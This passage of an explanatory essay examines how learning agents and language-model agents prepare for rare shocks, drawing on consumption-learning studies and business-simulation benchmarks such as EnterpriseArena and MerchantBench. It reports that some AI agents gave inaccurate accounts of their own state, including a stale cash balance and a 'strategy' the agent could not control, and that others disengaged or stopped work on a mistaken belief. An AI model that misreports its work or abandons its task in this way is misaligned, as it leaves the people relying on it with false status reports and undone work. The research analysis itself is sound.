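Averaging over many days corrects this, but slowly. An agent needs about ten episodes to learn that the crates pay off, just as researchers need about ten crisis calendars to see it. At p = 4%, the reserve is still worth holding, but it gains only 12 a day on average, and the agent needs about 43 episodes.

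### Four million years of saving

Economists have often assumed that people learn to make good decisions by trial and error, as Milton Friedman argued in 1953. *Individual Learning About Consumption* (Allen and Carroll, 2001) calculated how much experience a person would need to learn to save well this way.

The simulated consumer earns 0.7, 1 or 1.3 a year, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The consumer can save without interest but cannot borrow, and values next year's utility at 95% of this year's. Risk aversion is 3, so the marginal utility of spending c is 1/c³. This function is convex, which gives the consumer a precautionary reason to save.

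The best policy has no exact formula, but a rule with only two numbers comes very close:

$$C = \min\{X,\; 1 + \gamma\,(X - \bar X)\}$$

Here C is spending and X is all the money available this year, including income. The target $\bar X$ is the amount the consumer tries to have available, and γ sets how strongly spending responds when X is above or below it. The best values are $\bar X$ = 1.243 and γ = 0.233. A consumer at the target spends 1 and keeps about a quarter of a year's income in reserve. Spending rises to 1.06 when X is 1.5 and falls to 0.94 when X is 1.

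Allen and Carroll measured a rule's cost as the most that someone following the optimal rule would pay, once, to avoid switching to that rule permanently. The best two-number rule costs 0.003 of a year's average income, while spending everything each year costs about 0.57. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping some reserve, and getting its size exactly right adds very little.

Finding a good rule by experience is much harder. The consumer tests 400 combinations of target and γ, using each for a set number of years and adding up the discounted utility. Because discounting gives the first years the most weight, early luck would distort even an endless trial, so the consumer must repeat each trial from the same starting point and average the results. Allen and Carroll counted a choice as successful if the rule cost less than 0.05. Of the 400 rules, 20 met that standard. The table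 shows how many of 1,000 consumers succeeded when they started without savings.

| Length of each trial | 1 trial per rule | 10 trials | 50 trials | 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 17% | 18% | 13% |
| 20 years | 17% | 34% | 47% | 53% |
| 50 years | 24% | 46% | 68% | 86% |

Choosing a rule at random would succeed 5% of the time. The success rate rose above 80% only when each rule was tested in 200 trials of 50 years each, which takes 4 million years for all 400 rules. Allen and Carroll estimated that even an efficient search that tested only four rules would need at least 10,000 years.

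Running more ten-year trials hardly helps the consumer, probably because the trials give no credit for savings left at the end. The years after a trial ends carry about 60% of the total weight at this discount rate, so ignoring them favours rules that spend too much. More trials make the consumer more confident in the wrong rule. An agent that trains in short episodes can make the same mistake.

These consumers faced only ordinary income risk. One year in five was bad, and even then they earned 70% of their normal income. Learning to prepare for rare disasters would presumably take longer.

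Four million periods is more realistic for a machine. It amounts to about 67,000 episodes of the oil shop, which a small neural network could get through. But in E-Commerce Bench it amounts to about 11,000 simulated years, and Fan and colleagues ran 90.

### Learning from outcomes that did not happen

Howitt and Özak (2009), in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, found a much faster method. Their consumer doesn't wait for a rule's lifetime result. Each year, the consumer checks whether the last unit spent the year before would have been worth more now:

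$$e = \delta R\,u'(c_{t+1}) - u'(\hat c_t)$$

Here δ is the discount factor, R is the return on savings, u′ is marginal utility, $\hat c_t$ is what the rule prescribed last year and $c_{t+1}$ is spending this year. If e is positive, the consumer spent too much last year and adjusts the rule towards saving. The consumer needs to remember only ten numbers.

With Allen and Carroll's incomes and preferences, 35% of consumers had a rule within 0.5% of the optimum after 50 years, and 89% did after 500. The two papers measure losses differently, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 500 years and 4 million years.

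Rare disasters made learning much slower. In a separate comparison with risk aversion of 3.5, about 93% of consumers with ordinary incomes were within 3% of the optimum after 500 years. When Howitt and Özak used incomes that included a 5% chance of earning only 0.1 and an equally rare windfall, the share fell to 21–24%, depending on the measure. Yet saving mattered most with these incomes, since spending everything was equivalent to losing more than half of all consumption.

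Howitt and Özak point out that the consumer cannot tell a bad income draw from a bad rule. At an income of 0.1 and with no savings, an extra unit of spending is worth about 3,000 times as much as at an income of 1, so one disaster can change the rule a lot. In another version, the consumer knew the odds and averaged over every income they could have received. After 50 years, this raised the share within 3% of the optimum from about 5% to 23–28%.

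Their results also suggest why an agent might never begin to save. With Allen and Carroll's preferences, consumers who spent everything lost 4.1% of equivalent consumption, while those who followed a randomly chosen sensible rule lost 5.0% on average. Consumers who try saving will therefore often be disappointed and go back to spending everything. A shop agent that explores at random could settle on keeping its shelves empty for the same reason.

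Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues (2013), in *Learning the Optimal Buffer-Stock Consumption Rule of Carroll*, also disputed Allen and Carroll's pessimism. In their simulations, neither purely adaptive learning nor imitation led to satisfactory saving. Agents did much better when they formed expectations from a mental model they kept revising, and some reached the optimum. Like the consumers who knew the odds, these agents could judge a rule by more than what had happened to them.

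The evidence on imitation is mixed, and the details of how agents learn from each other evidently matter. When Howitt and Özak let each of 200 consumers see how two neighbours were revising their rules, 95% came within 0.5% of the optimum after 100 years, compared with 42% of those learning alone. *Social Learning about Consumption* also reports that a simple model of social learning converges quickly towards the optimum. Reinforcement learning can pool experience more directly than imitation does, since many copies of an agent can run at once and update the same weights.

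### Shocks that never turn up

None of these methods helps if the agent never experiences the shock. If a shock has a 1% chance of occurring in each episode, an agent has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never meeting it in 100 episodes. The agent needs 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. If there are ten independent kinds of shock, each with a 1% chance per episode, only about 1% of agents will meet all ten within 100 episodes.

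An agent that learns from reward alone can find out how much a reserve helps only if it sometimes has one when the shock comes. If it happens to stock up in 5% of episodes, it will have a reserve during a shock about once in 2,000 episodes.

Some methods need less data than this suggests. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a state from the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. In the shop, it might therefore combine records of a steady wholesaler becoming strained with other records of a strained wholesaler closing. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives mathematical support for the finding that related methods can predict rare events from records much shorter than the events' usual timescale. This should help most when a crisis develops in stages, but it offers little help when there is no earlier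 stage to learn from.

### Making crises common in training

A designer who controls the simulator can make crises more frequent during training, but then has to correct for the change. At p = 2%, the 50 extra crates lose 19 a day. If the designer starts crises on 20% of training days and the agent treats this as the true rate, the crates appear to gain 260 a day, and the agent learns to hold a reserve that it shouldn't.

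The usual correction is importance sampling. It multiplies each result by the true probability of what happened, divided by its probability in training. Crisis days get a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, and ordinary days get 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. The average gain per day is then

$$0.20 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}500 \;-\; 0.80 \times 1.225 \times 50 = -19,$$

which is correct. The agent also gets there sooner. At the true rate, it takes about 520 days for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, but with frequent crises and weights it takes about 80.

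*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) presents an algorithm for shocks that the agent does not cause. During training, the algorithm adjusts how often the rare event occurs according to how much the event contributes to the value of each state. The paper's largest example is a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link fails about once every 1,460 days, and without spare links, any failure leaves some traffic undelivered and incurs a large penalty. The algorithm made each link fail about every 54 days in training. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while a standard method's estimates varied widely.

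The algorithm only evaluated a fixed plan and did not learn to build spare links. It also needs the true probability of a failure, which is often unknown in practice, but the designer of a simulated world can look it up.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) improved the agent's policy while learning how often to train it on rare events. It adapted a standard task in which an agent drives a car up a hill, so that in 1% of episodes the landscape shifted and the penalties were 1,000 times larger. A standard algorithm improved only in normal episodes, which contributed almost nothing to the average penalty. *OFFER*'s algorithm learned to use the rare landscape in about 80% of training episodes, and the agent learned to handle it. *FIRE* (2022) uses similar weights to learn a backup policy for computing services that may fail. This is closer to holding a reserve, because the operator has to arrange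 a backup before the failure.

The correction matters less if the agent can see the shock before it has to act, because it can then learn a separate response to the shifted landscape, however often the shift occurs in training. In another version of their task, Ciosek and Whiteson hid the shift, so the agent needed a single policy for both landscapes, and the best policy depended on the true odds of a shift. Decisions about reserves are always like this second case, because the agent has to make them before it knows whether a shock will come.

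Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study the same problem in adaptive curricula, which choose training worlds to suit an agent's progress. They show that changing how often hidden chance events occur can produce a policy that is wrong for the true frequencies, and they propose a correction and prove that it avoids this. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that such curricula can severely degrade performance.

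Alignment researchers could easily misread an agent trained without the correction. If crises occur on 20% of days in training but 2% in testing, the agent will hold 50 extra crates at a steady loss. It will appear to gather stock for its own sake, although it is acting on the odds of a crisis it learned in training.

### A car dealer in a long crisis

*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) tests how learned policies perform during a prolonged shock. A simulated dealer sells used cars in three price classes. It orders cars once per period and sets prices as each customer arrives. Holding unsold cars costs money, but the dealer is penalized when a customer finds no car, so extra stock could help in a shortage.

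The experiment compares two ways of ordering and two ways of pricing. Ordering either follows a standard rule, which refills stock to a target based on recent demand, or uses a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Pricing either adds a fixed 30% to cost or uses a learned policy. The learned policies continue to update throughout the run.

Each run lasts 5,500 periods. From periods 3,000 to 3,300, demand alternately surges and drops while suppliers fill only part of each order. Cho and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 30 times, using the same customers and shocks for each combination. The table gives average profit per period in thousands of dollars, excluding the first 450 periods.

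| Ordering | Pricing | Whole run | During the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Fixed | 182.3 | 152.1 |
| Learned | Fixed | 186.1 | 160.1 |
| Rule | Learned | 230.7 | 187.9 |
| Learned | Learned | 242.8 | 210.1 |

During the shock, the dealer that learned both earned 11.8% more than the one that learned only pricing. Learned pricing accounted for most of the improvement over the fixed rules. Learning both also brought 14.2 more per period than the sum of the separate gains, but the confidence interval includes zero. In the recovery, this extra gain was 53.4 and clearly positive.

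This dealer probably did not do better by stocking up in advance. Cho and colleagues don't report stock levels just before the long shock, but they do for an experiment with repeated shorter shocks to demand and supply. There, the dealer that learned only pricing entered the shocks with slightly more cars than the one that learned both. The dealer that learned both charged higher prices, lost slightly fewer sales and had more cars left at the end of the shocks, so a larger initial reserve cannot explain its advantage in that experiment.

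The dealer had even less opportunity to prepare for the long shock. Cho and colleagues describe the periods before it as regular, so the policies had apparently not been exposed to anything like it. The policies also could not observe shocks in advance and, unlike the prospective learners on the foraging track, had no pattern from which to predict the change.

Reacting well can still involve some preparation. A dealer that raises prices early in a shortage keeps cars for customers who come later in the same shortage. Researchers could separate this from stocking up in advance by running a fork test from just before period 3,000 and giving both dealers identical stock. If the difference in profit stays the same, it comes from how the dealers react.

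### What training gives away

The car dealer was still learning when the shock came, but an agent that has finished training on thousands of crises can have the odds of one stored in its weights, even if its prompt never mentions a crisis. If that agent opens on the first day with 60 crates, it may have shown no more foresight than an agent whose prompt states the odds.

An agent trained on shocks therefore learns that they happen, and the designer can only limit how much else it learns about them, for example by drawing a new shock rate for each episode.

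All expectations come from experience, and preparation based on them is still real. People who store food for the winter learned about winter from earlier winters. But reward can also produce the behaviour without the expectation. An agent that earned more in training when its shelves were full may keep them full for that reason alone, much as the agent in Thorstad's example kept collecting keys it no longer needed. On an ordinary day, this agent and one that expects a shock both have 60 crates, so their stock doesn't show which is which.

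Testing the agent on a kind of shock that was absent from training has the same problem as the withdrawn coins. If a flood blocks the road without warning and the agent survives, this shows that its usual reserve is useful against floods, not that it expected one.

New shocks reveal more if the agent has a chance to respond differently:

- **A new warning.** The agent trained with late deliveries as the only sign of trouble, but now the wholesaler starts asking for payment in advance. If the agent buys extra oil, it has learned something more general than how to respond to late deliveries.
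- **A new remedy.** Earlier shocks required oil, but the signs now point to a need for cash. An agent with a fixed habit will hold the wrong reserve.
- **A second occurrence.** The same new shock comes twice in one episode. An agent that was unprepared the first time and prepared the second has probably learned from the first.

To test language-model agents this way, researchers would need to invent shocks and warning signs that the training text does not cover.

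A test can also leave out the shocks altogether. Suppose the daily chance of a crisis in training was 1%, 5% or 10%, each in a third of episodes, and the test episode has no crises. An agent that knows these rates and updates its estimate each day should drop its 50 extra crates after 17 quiet days, when the chance of a crisis the next day falls just below the break-even point of 3.2%. An agent that has learned only the average rate of 5.3% will keep them.

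## How language-model agents fared when conditions turned

Researchers can also test language-model agents that have had no training in the simulated world. In 2026, several research groups put such agents in charge of simulated companies and let conditions worsen without warning. They mostly wanted to know whether a model can run a business for a long time, so their results are only indirect evidence about how agents prepare.

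### A lender with $15 million

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which the agent is the chief financial officer of a consumer lender. The company starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with loans of about $10,000 each. An episode lasts 132 months, but ends early with a score of zero if cash falls below zero.

Each month the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check the bank balance, read company records, study past market data or forecast cash flow under assumptions it supplies. It then either closes the books to get accurate accounts, asks for funds, or passes.

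A request for funds can fail, and a successful one brings in 70–100% of the amount requested after a random delay of one to six months. Debt is easier to get than money from new shares, but the company must repay it with interest. New shares require no later payments, although each successful issue cuts the next one's chance of success by a quarter.

In every run, the economy follows real monthly data from January 2015 to December 2025, including growth, unemployment, interest rates and stock-market volatility. Only the company's own results, such as its margins and customer growth, vary at random between runs. The agent sees the economic data only up to the current month. Han and colleagues replaced the dates with labels such as "Jan 2xx0" so that models could not use prior knowledge of the pandemic or of particular rate rises, though a model might still recognise the figures.

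Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, ran the same company. The table compares them with three of the 11 models.

| Operator | Runs that survived | Average length in months | Average funds raised | Average peak cash | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 131 | $207.1M | $181.2M | $152.2M |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | $92.4M | $100.2M | $78.8M |
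| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | $61.9M | $54.2M | $26.1M |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | $1.7M | $38.9M | $0 |

Model size did not predict success. Qwen3.5-9B is one of the two smallest models tested, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived only 20% of the time. Five of the 11 models never survived.

These percentages come from very few runs. Han and colleagues describe the results as averages of five runs, but five runs cannot produce Gemini's 50% survival rate. The spread in its scores and run lengths fits two runs, one of which survived. The results table gives an average survival rate of 26%, which appears to include the humans, since the 11 models alone average 19%. The abstract's figure of 16% is the share of all the models' runs that survived.

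### Two ways to run out of money

In one of two failed runs that Han and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.4 made nine tool calls in the first month and found that growth in lending had recently consumed $52.1 million. It concluded that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. It then ran a 12-month forecast with the default assumptions, which showed cash rising to $30.6 million, and dropped the concern.

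The forecast was right about the direction, as cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24. But over months 1 to 26, the agent used no tools in 15 months and passed every time. By month 34, only $1.9 million was left. Cash recovered to about $15 million by month 52 and then fell again. In month 57 the agent wrote that cash was healthy at $10.66 million, but the company had $6.3 million. A month later the agent cited the $6.3 million, but the company had $0.55 million, and it ran out of money in month 59.

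GPT-5.4 passed in 99.1% of months across its runs. The early passes in this run followed from a forecast, as they might for an agent that confidently expected good times. The late passes look more like disengagement, because the agent quoted an old bank balance when one tool call would have given it the new one, and optimism about the economy does not explain that. The late passes are therefore weak evidence of how likely the agent thought a downturn was.

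The delay in funding made this especially dangerous, because an agent that waits until its balance looks alarming has usually waited too long. To be sure of having money by month 58, the agent needed a request to succeed by month 52, when cash had just recovered. By month 57, even a successful request had only a one-in-six chance of bringing money the following month.

Qwen3.5-397B failed despite being much more attentive. Between months 1 and 17, it ran 25 forecasts and checked market data 20 times, but it never closed the books. It compared forecasts that assumed loan growth of 0.89%, 2% and 3% a month, chose 3%, and kept reporting this as its strategy while the loan book shrank. The agent apparently mistook its forecast for a decision, but it had no way to set loan growth, which was only an assumption it entered in the forecasting tool. It finally asked for funds in month 33 with $261,000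 left, and the company ran out of cash before the funds could arrive.

Han and colleagues report that most failures cluster around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turn from favourable to adverse. But Qwen's cash was almost gone by month 33 and GPT-5.4's came close to zero in month 34, too early for a downturn that began in month 40 to be the cause. GPT-5.4's runs lasted 43 months on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Three runs ending in month 33 and two in month 59 would give those figures, as would other combinations, so some of the apparent cluster may come from averaging early failures with late ones.

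The historical dates raise a similar doubt. Months 40 to 60 correspond to May 2018 to January 2020, so a company that failed during those months did so before the pandemic reached the data.

### Did the experts see the downturn coming?

Han and colleagues write that the human baseline "anticipates this transition", because the experts built up cash in the first 20 months and had more than $150 million at the peak. The experts certainly had a reserve when conditions worsened. Whether they expected a downturn is harder to tell, because the scoring gave them another reason to raise money:

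$$\text{Score} = 5 \times \text{last year's revenue} + \text{final cash} - \$5{,}000 \times \text{tool calls}.$$

Final cash counts in full toward the score, and the formula subtracts nothing for issuing new shares. An agent that raises $50 million by issuing shares and leaves it in the bank for ten years adds $50 million to its score, even if the economy never falters. The published rules also don't make large requests less likely to succeed than small ones.

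In the oil shop, a reserve was worthwhile only if a crisis was likely enough to justify the cost of holding it. Here, money from shares costs nothing to hold and counts as profit at the end, so raising it is worthwhile even if the agent is certain that no crisis will come. The experts finished with an average of $136.7 million in cash, about 90% of their score, and had raised $131.1 million by issuing shares.

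The score doesn't explain why the experts raised money early, since it would have rewarded money raised in year nine just as much as money raised in year one. The timing suggests that they also worried about running out, but anyone who has managed a lender's finances might worry about that in any economy. The models' prompt also made solvency the primary objective, which is a reason to hold cash even without predicting anything about month 40.

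The two experts don't appear to have shared a plan either. They raised an average of $76 million in debt, with a standard deviation of $107.4 million, which fits one borrowing about $152 million and the other nothing. Because they apparently followed different strategies, the average is a poor guide to what either expected.

Qwen3.5-9B is the best evidence that an agent can build a large reserve for an unrelated reason. It was the only model whose cash came anywhere near the experts', yet it rated the risk as low in the first month. By month 3 it had requested funds because, it said, the loan portfolio was shrinking and the company needed to grow it aggressively. That may not have been its real reason, but the explanation didn't mention a downturn. The money raised for growth also helped the company survive.

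A small reserve is just as hard to interpret. Near the end of its failed run, GPT-5.4 noted that revenue and cash both raised its score, yet it still avoided issuing new shares because they would dilute ownership, though dilution didn't affect the score. Issuing shares would have raised its score even without a crisis, so its failure to raise money doesn't show that it thought a crisis was unlikely.

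The experts and the models also differ less than the paper's text suggests. Han and colleagues write that most models stayed near their initial $15 million, but their results show average peaks between $38.8 million and $77.5 million for every model except Qwen3.5-9B, which peaked higher. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest peak, $38.8 million, and it raised nothing. Its cash apparently grew because repayments came in faster than new loans went out. An agent in this world can therefore reach about $39 million by doing nothing, so only cash beyond that can show preparation.

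Nobody asked the experts or the models how likely they thought a downturn was. The results support the claim that those who raised a lot of money early tended to survive, but don't show that anyone raised it because they expected a downturn.

### Later runs with a routine for asking early

In *Procedural Graphs*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran EnterpriseArena with four models and 50 test episodes per setup. They describe three scheduled crises that the agent is not told about. For three of the models, they report survival with and without a form of step-by-step guidance.

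| Model | Survived without guidance | Survived with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 34% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's survival rate of 6% is far below the 50% in the earlier paper. The two teams may have set up the agent differently, but the earlier figure came from only two runs, too few to estimate a survival rate.

The guidance comes from a procedural graph, which lists steps with notes on when to take each one, how to do it and what to avoid. After each action, a second call to the same model takes the part of the graph that follows from that action and generates advice for the next step. In one sample note, Lu and colleagues advise requesting money early when projected cash falls below a safety margin, because funding takes time to arrive.

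Gemini's gain of 28 percentage points is much larger than chance would normally produce in 50 runs. Sonnet and Grok each gained 14 points, which is only about one and a half times the standard error, so neither gain is convincing on its own.

Lu and colleagues found that "anticipatory fundraising", meaning asking for money well before it ran out, tracked survival across all four models. The fourth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised nothing without guidance. With guidance, it began asking during stable months and raised $9.39 million on average, so it could evidently carry out the right plan once prompted. But asking early because the guidance recommends it does not show that an agent expects a crisis. The same is true of a shop agent that stocks up because its prompt tells it to.

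In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model write the graph. Over ten rounds, the model compared failed runs with successful ones and proposed changes, and the program kept a change only if survival on separate validation runs did not fall. The first round produced a routine in which the agent checked its cash and forecast how long it would last before deciding on funding, and validation survival rose from 0% to 45%. The second round added a step for rereading saved notes, and survival rose to 80%. With the final graph, the agent survived 85% of 20 test runs, while the agent without guidance survived none.

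The jump from rereading notes suggests that forgetting caused some of the failures. In EnterpriseArena, the agent's conversation resets every month, so only its notes carry over. An agent that nearly ran out of cash in month 34 may not know about it in month 52, and more foresight would not help if the agent has forgotten the evidence it needs.

The 85% result also doesn't show that the agent can handle crises at other times. In the original world, the economy follows the same path in every run, and only the company's own luck changes. If Lu and colleagues kept that design, the model that wrote the graph learned from the same crises that the agent later faced in the test. They told the model to leave out details of individual runs, so the graph is less likely to contain dates. But an agent that habitually raised money in the first two years would still do well on this path, even if it didn't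 understand why.

### Shops with other kinds of trouble

Other simulated businesses contain unannounced disruptions. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs an online store for 365 days. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it runs a supermarket for 180 days. In Vending-Bench 2, which the company Andon Labs created and Epoch AI describes, it runs a vending-machine business for a year.

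| World | Disruptions | What could have helped | What the designers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerchantBench | Suppliers change prices, withdraw products or ship late; customers demand refunds | Cash and replacement products, but not stock | Final net assets, fines, store rating, activity |
| RetailBench | News shifts demand or supplier costs | Extra stock that keeps, and cash for rent | Days survived, net worth, days with a product out of stock |
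| Vending-Bench 2 | Deliveries arrive late or never; suppliers act against the agent; customers demand refunds | Spare stock, a second supplier and cash | Money at the end of the year |

None of these measures records whether the agent had a reserve before a disruption, or whether the reserve made a difference.

MerchantBench gives the agent little reason to line up a second supplier in advance. The store buys each item only after a customer orders it, so the agent cannot hold stock. If a supplier withdraws a product, the agent can search a catalogue of 98,843 products from 36,576 suppliers and list another. Like the oil shop with hourly deliveries, this world mostly rewards a quick response. A simple program that checked suppliers every day and replaced affected products finished with more money than 6 of the 16 combinations of model and agent software.

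Cash is more useful there. The store starts with only 2,000 yuan and pays the supplier as soon as an order arrives, but receives the customer's money some time after delivery, so it cannot fill new orders if it runs out of cash. However, the score counts cash in full, as in EnterpriseArena, so a large balance may be profit rather than a precaution.

Three people without e-commerce experience averaged about 217,600 yuan in MerchantBench. The best combination of model and agent software, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, averaged about 59,500. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents becoming less active or sticking with poor strategies. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, when one supplier's withdrawal would have removed a third of what it sold.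 The agent became more vulnerable to disruptions because it misjudged customers, not because it judged suppliers to be safe.

Two other runs show how expectations can stop an agent from acting. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act. On day 282, with 83 days left, Qwen3.7-Max concluded that the year would end on day 285 and stopped filling empty product slots. If the end had been three days away, building up the store would have made little sense. An agent may therefore fail to prepare because it misjudges how much time is left, even if it judges the risk of a disruption correctly.

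Agents in RetailBench have a better reason to hold stock, because demand for a product can rise suddenly while deliveries take days. Spoilage limits how much is worth keeping. Each product has five suppliers, but switching between them may not protect the store from bad news about costs. In the simulator's equations, the effect of such news depends on the product and the day, not the supplier, so it apparently raises every supplier's price for that product.

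For each of seven models, Zhang and colleagues report only the run that survived longest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 lasted all 180 days, Kimi K2.6 lasted 130, and the other four failed between days 58 and 73. The store starts with a budget of 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent, so without sales it could cover only 50 days of rent. The four early failures were probably due more to weak everyday trading than to surprises in the news.

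The number of days with a product out of stock is a misleading measure of reserves, because a single missing product is enough for a day to count. GPT-5.5 had such shortages on 76% of days, and a scripted policy with access to hidden information had them on 68%, although it finished with more than five times GPT-5.5's net worth. GLM-5.1 had them on only 23% of days but was out of business after 60 days. It sold about four different products a day, compared with more than 30 for the two stores that survived. A better measure would record both the sales lost after each demand shock and the stock the agent held the evening before.

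Vending-Bench 2 reports the average final bank balance over five runs. An agent with spare stock can keep selling when a delivery fails, but one that keeps no spare stock may earn more in a year when few deliveries fail. The final balance also depends on luck, pricing and bargaining skill, so it does not isolate the value of preparation.

### A market where warnings are worth checking

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing preparation. Its agent runs an export business with $80,000 while demand, supplier costs, tariffs and shipping conditions change. Some events have warning signs, but some signs are false, and the agent can look for more evidence before investing.

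To check that the events mattered, Pan and colleagues compared scripted strategies that differed only in how they handled these signs. A strategy that checked the evidence before investing finished with $6,600 more than one that followed every rumour, and about $23,900 more than one that ignored events. Heeding warnings can therefore raise earnings in this world, but the comparison does not show that any language model earned its money that way.

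Agents in Business Arena need to buy stock to make money. The three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5) reinvested their takings and spent between 150% and 199% of their starting capital over the run. Qwen3.7-Max spent only 22% and finished near the bottom. The same reluctance to spend would not have hurt its result in EnterpriseArena. Judged by cash alone, an agent that holds a large balance would look cautious in both simulations, but in Business Arena the balance can also mean that the agent failed to find anything worth buying.

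Gemini 3.1 Pro finished first among the 15 models in Business Arena, with an average of $188,488, but survived only 6% of its unguided runs in EnterpriseArena. The two worlds differ in tools, length and memory, which can explain the contrast, but the results suggest that a low survival rate in one simulated company is poor evidence that a model is generally unable to prepare. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested, so the survival rates shouldn't be used to judge what current systems can do.

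Business Arena can save the agent's context and files along with the exact state of the market, then run several different continuations from that point. Researchers could use this for the fork test described earlier.

### Three controls for EnterpriseArena

An agent that raises $100 million in its first 20 months may be responding to signs of a downturn, may be cautious in any economy, or may be raising cash because it adds to the score. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing versions that remove the downturn, announce it, or leave cash out of the score.

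| Reason for raising money | Downturn and its signs removed | Downturn announced | Cash left out of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a downturn | Raises less | Raises as much or more | Still raises money |
| Caution in any economy | Raises as much | May raise more | Still raises money |
| A higher score | Raises as much | Raises as much | Raises much less |

Running the simulation without the downturn can show whether the downturn caused the failures. If GPT-5.4 still goes bankrupt in month 33 or 59, the cause is ordinary lending or its neglect of the accounts. But if the two versions are identical until month 40, they can't show whether early market data prompted an agent to raise money, because the agent has the same information in the first 20 months of both. To test that, researchers also need a version whose early data contain no signs of trouble. New experts would have to play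 each version, because the original two now know what happens.

The announcement could state that credit will tighten and cash flow will weaken between months 40 and 60. It should appear in every month's message, since the agent's conversation resets. This helps separate agents that cannot plan for a downturn from those that didn't expect one or didn't think about it, as does giving the date of a crisis in the oil shop. GPT-5.4 no longer checked its bank balance in its later months, so it might well pass then even after an announcement.

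Leaving cash out of the score removes the reward for raising money that the company never uses, but issuing new shares would still carry no penalty. An agent could then raise a very large reserve even if it judged a downturn very unlikely. The designer should therefore also charge for holding money. With cash excluded, the experts' average score would have been about $15.5 million, nearly all of it from revenue. An adequate reserve that cost $1 million over the whole run would be worth holding only if it had more than about a 6.5% chance of saving the company. An agent that maximized the score would then have a reason to stop raising money once it had enough.

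These controls work best together. As long as cash counts in the score, an announcement may not change the agent's behavior, because the agent already has a reason to raise as much cash as it can. Researchers should therefore change the score and add the charge first, then compare the calm, unannounced and announced versions under those rules. Five runs of each version would be too few. If the true survival rate is 50%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five runs and about 7 with fifty.

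## Reading expectations from what agents choose

The controls for EnterpriseArena could show why an agent raised money, but not how likely it thought a downturn was. Researchers can estimate the probability the agent assigns to a downturn from how much it will pay to stay prepared.

### Raising the holding cost

The oil shop's break-even rule is h/(b + h), where h is the holding cost and b is the cost of a missing crate. An agent that follows this rule drops its 50 extra crates once storage costs too much for the risk it sees. The designer can therefore raise h in steps and see when the agent drops the crates. With b at 30, the break-even points are as follows.

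| Holding cost per crate | Break-even chance of a crisis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 25% |

An agent that gives up its reserve just as h reaches 3 acts as if the chance of a crisis tomorrow were about 9%. If the designer tests only whole-number values of h, and the agent keeps its reserve when h is 2 but gives it up when h is 3, the implied chance is between 6.3% and 9.1%.

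Raising the storage fee day by day within one run would make its effect hard to separate from that of the agent learning more about the wholesaler. It is better to save the run one evening and continue it in several copies, each with a different fee for that night. Researchers should run each copy perhaps 20 times and look for the fee at which the agent keeps its reserve in half the runs. The agent might also take a higher fee as a sign of trouble. If the program draws the fee at random and tells the agent so, the fee carries no information about the wholesaler.

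The same method can measure how large a crisis the agent expects. Suppose customers in a crisis might want either 30 or 60 crates, and the agent gives up crates 31 to 60 when h reaches 2 but keeps crates 11 to 30 until h reaches 5. It then acts as if there were a 6.3% chance that customers will want 60 crates and a 14.3% chance that they will want at least 30. It therefore seems to put the chance of the smaller crisis at about 8%.

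### Why one choice fits many beliefs

These figures assume that the agent counts a missing crate as costing 30, as the designer does. A language model might put a higher cost on turning customers away. Dropping the reserve at h = 3 implies a crisis probability of about 5% if the agent counts a missing crate as costing 60, and about 1% if it counts the cost as 300.

Trying more holding costs would not help. At the point where the agent gives up its reserve,

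$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times b = h,$$

so the choice reveals only the product of the odds and the private cost. Economists call this an identification problem: several explanations fit the data, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Choices among menus in Kreps's theory have the same problem.

Researchers can make a similar mistake if they misjudge an agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent has 2,000 in cash and values money logarithmically, so each coin matters more the poorer the agent is. It would give up the crates at h = 3 if it put the chance of a crisis at about 5.3%. Researchers who assumed it cared only about average profit would infer a chance of 9.1%.

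Patience matters when the agent has to give up reward long before the reserve is useful. Suppose it can give up 3 units of reward today for a crate that will arrive in 20 days. The crate will prevent a loss of 30 units if there is a crisis that day, but will otherwise be worthless. A perfectly patient agent should take the crate if it puts the chance of a crisis above 10%. An agent that values each day's reward at 95% of the previous day's should take it only if it puts the chance above 28%. An agent that refuses may expect a crisis but care little about rewards 20 days away.

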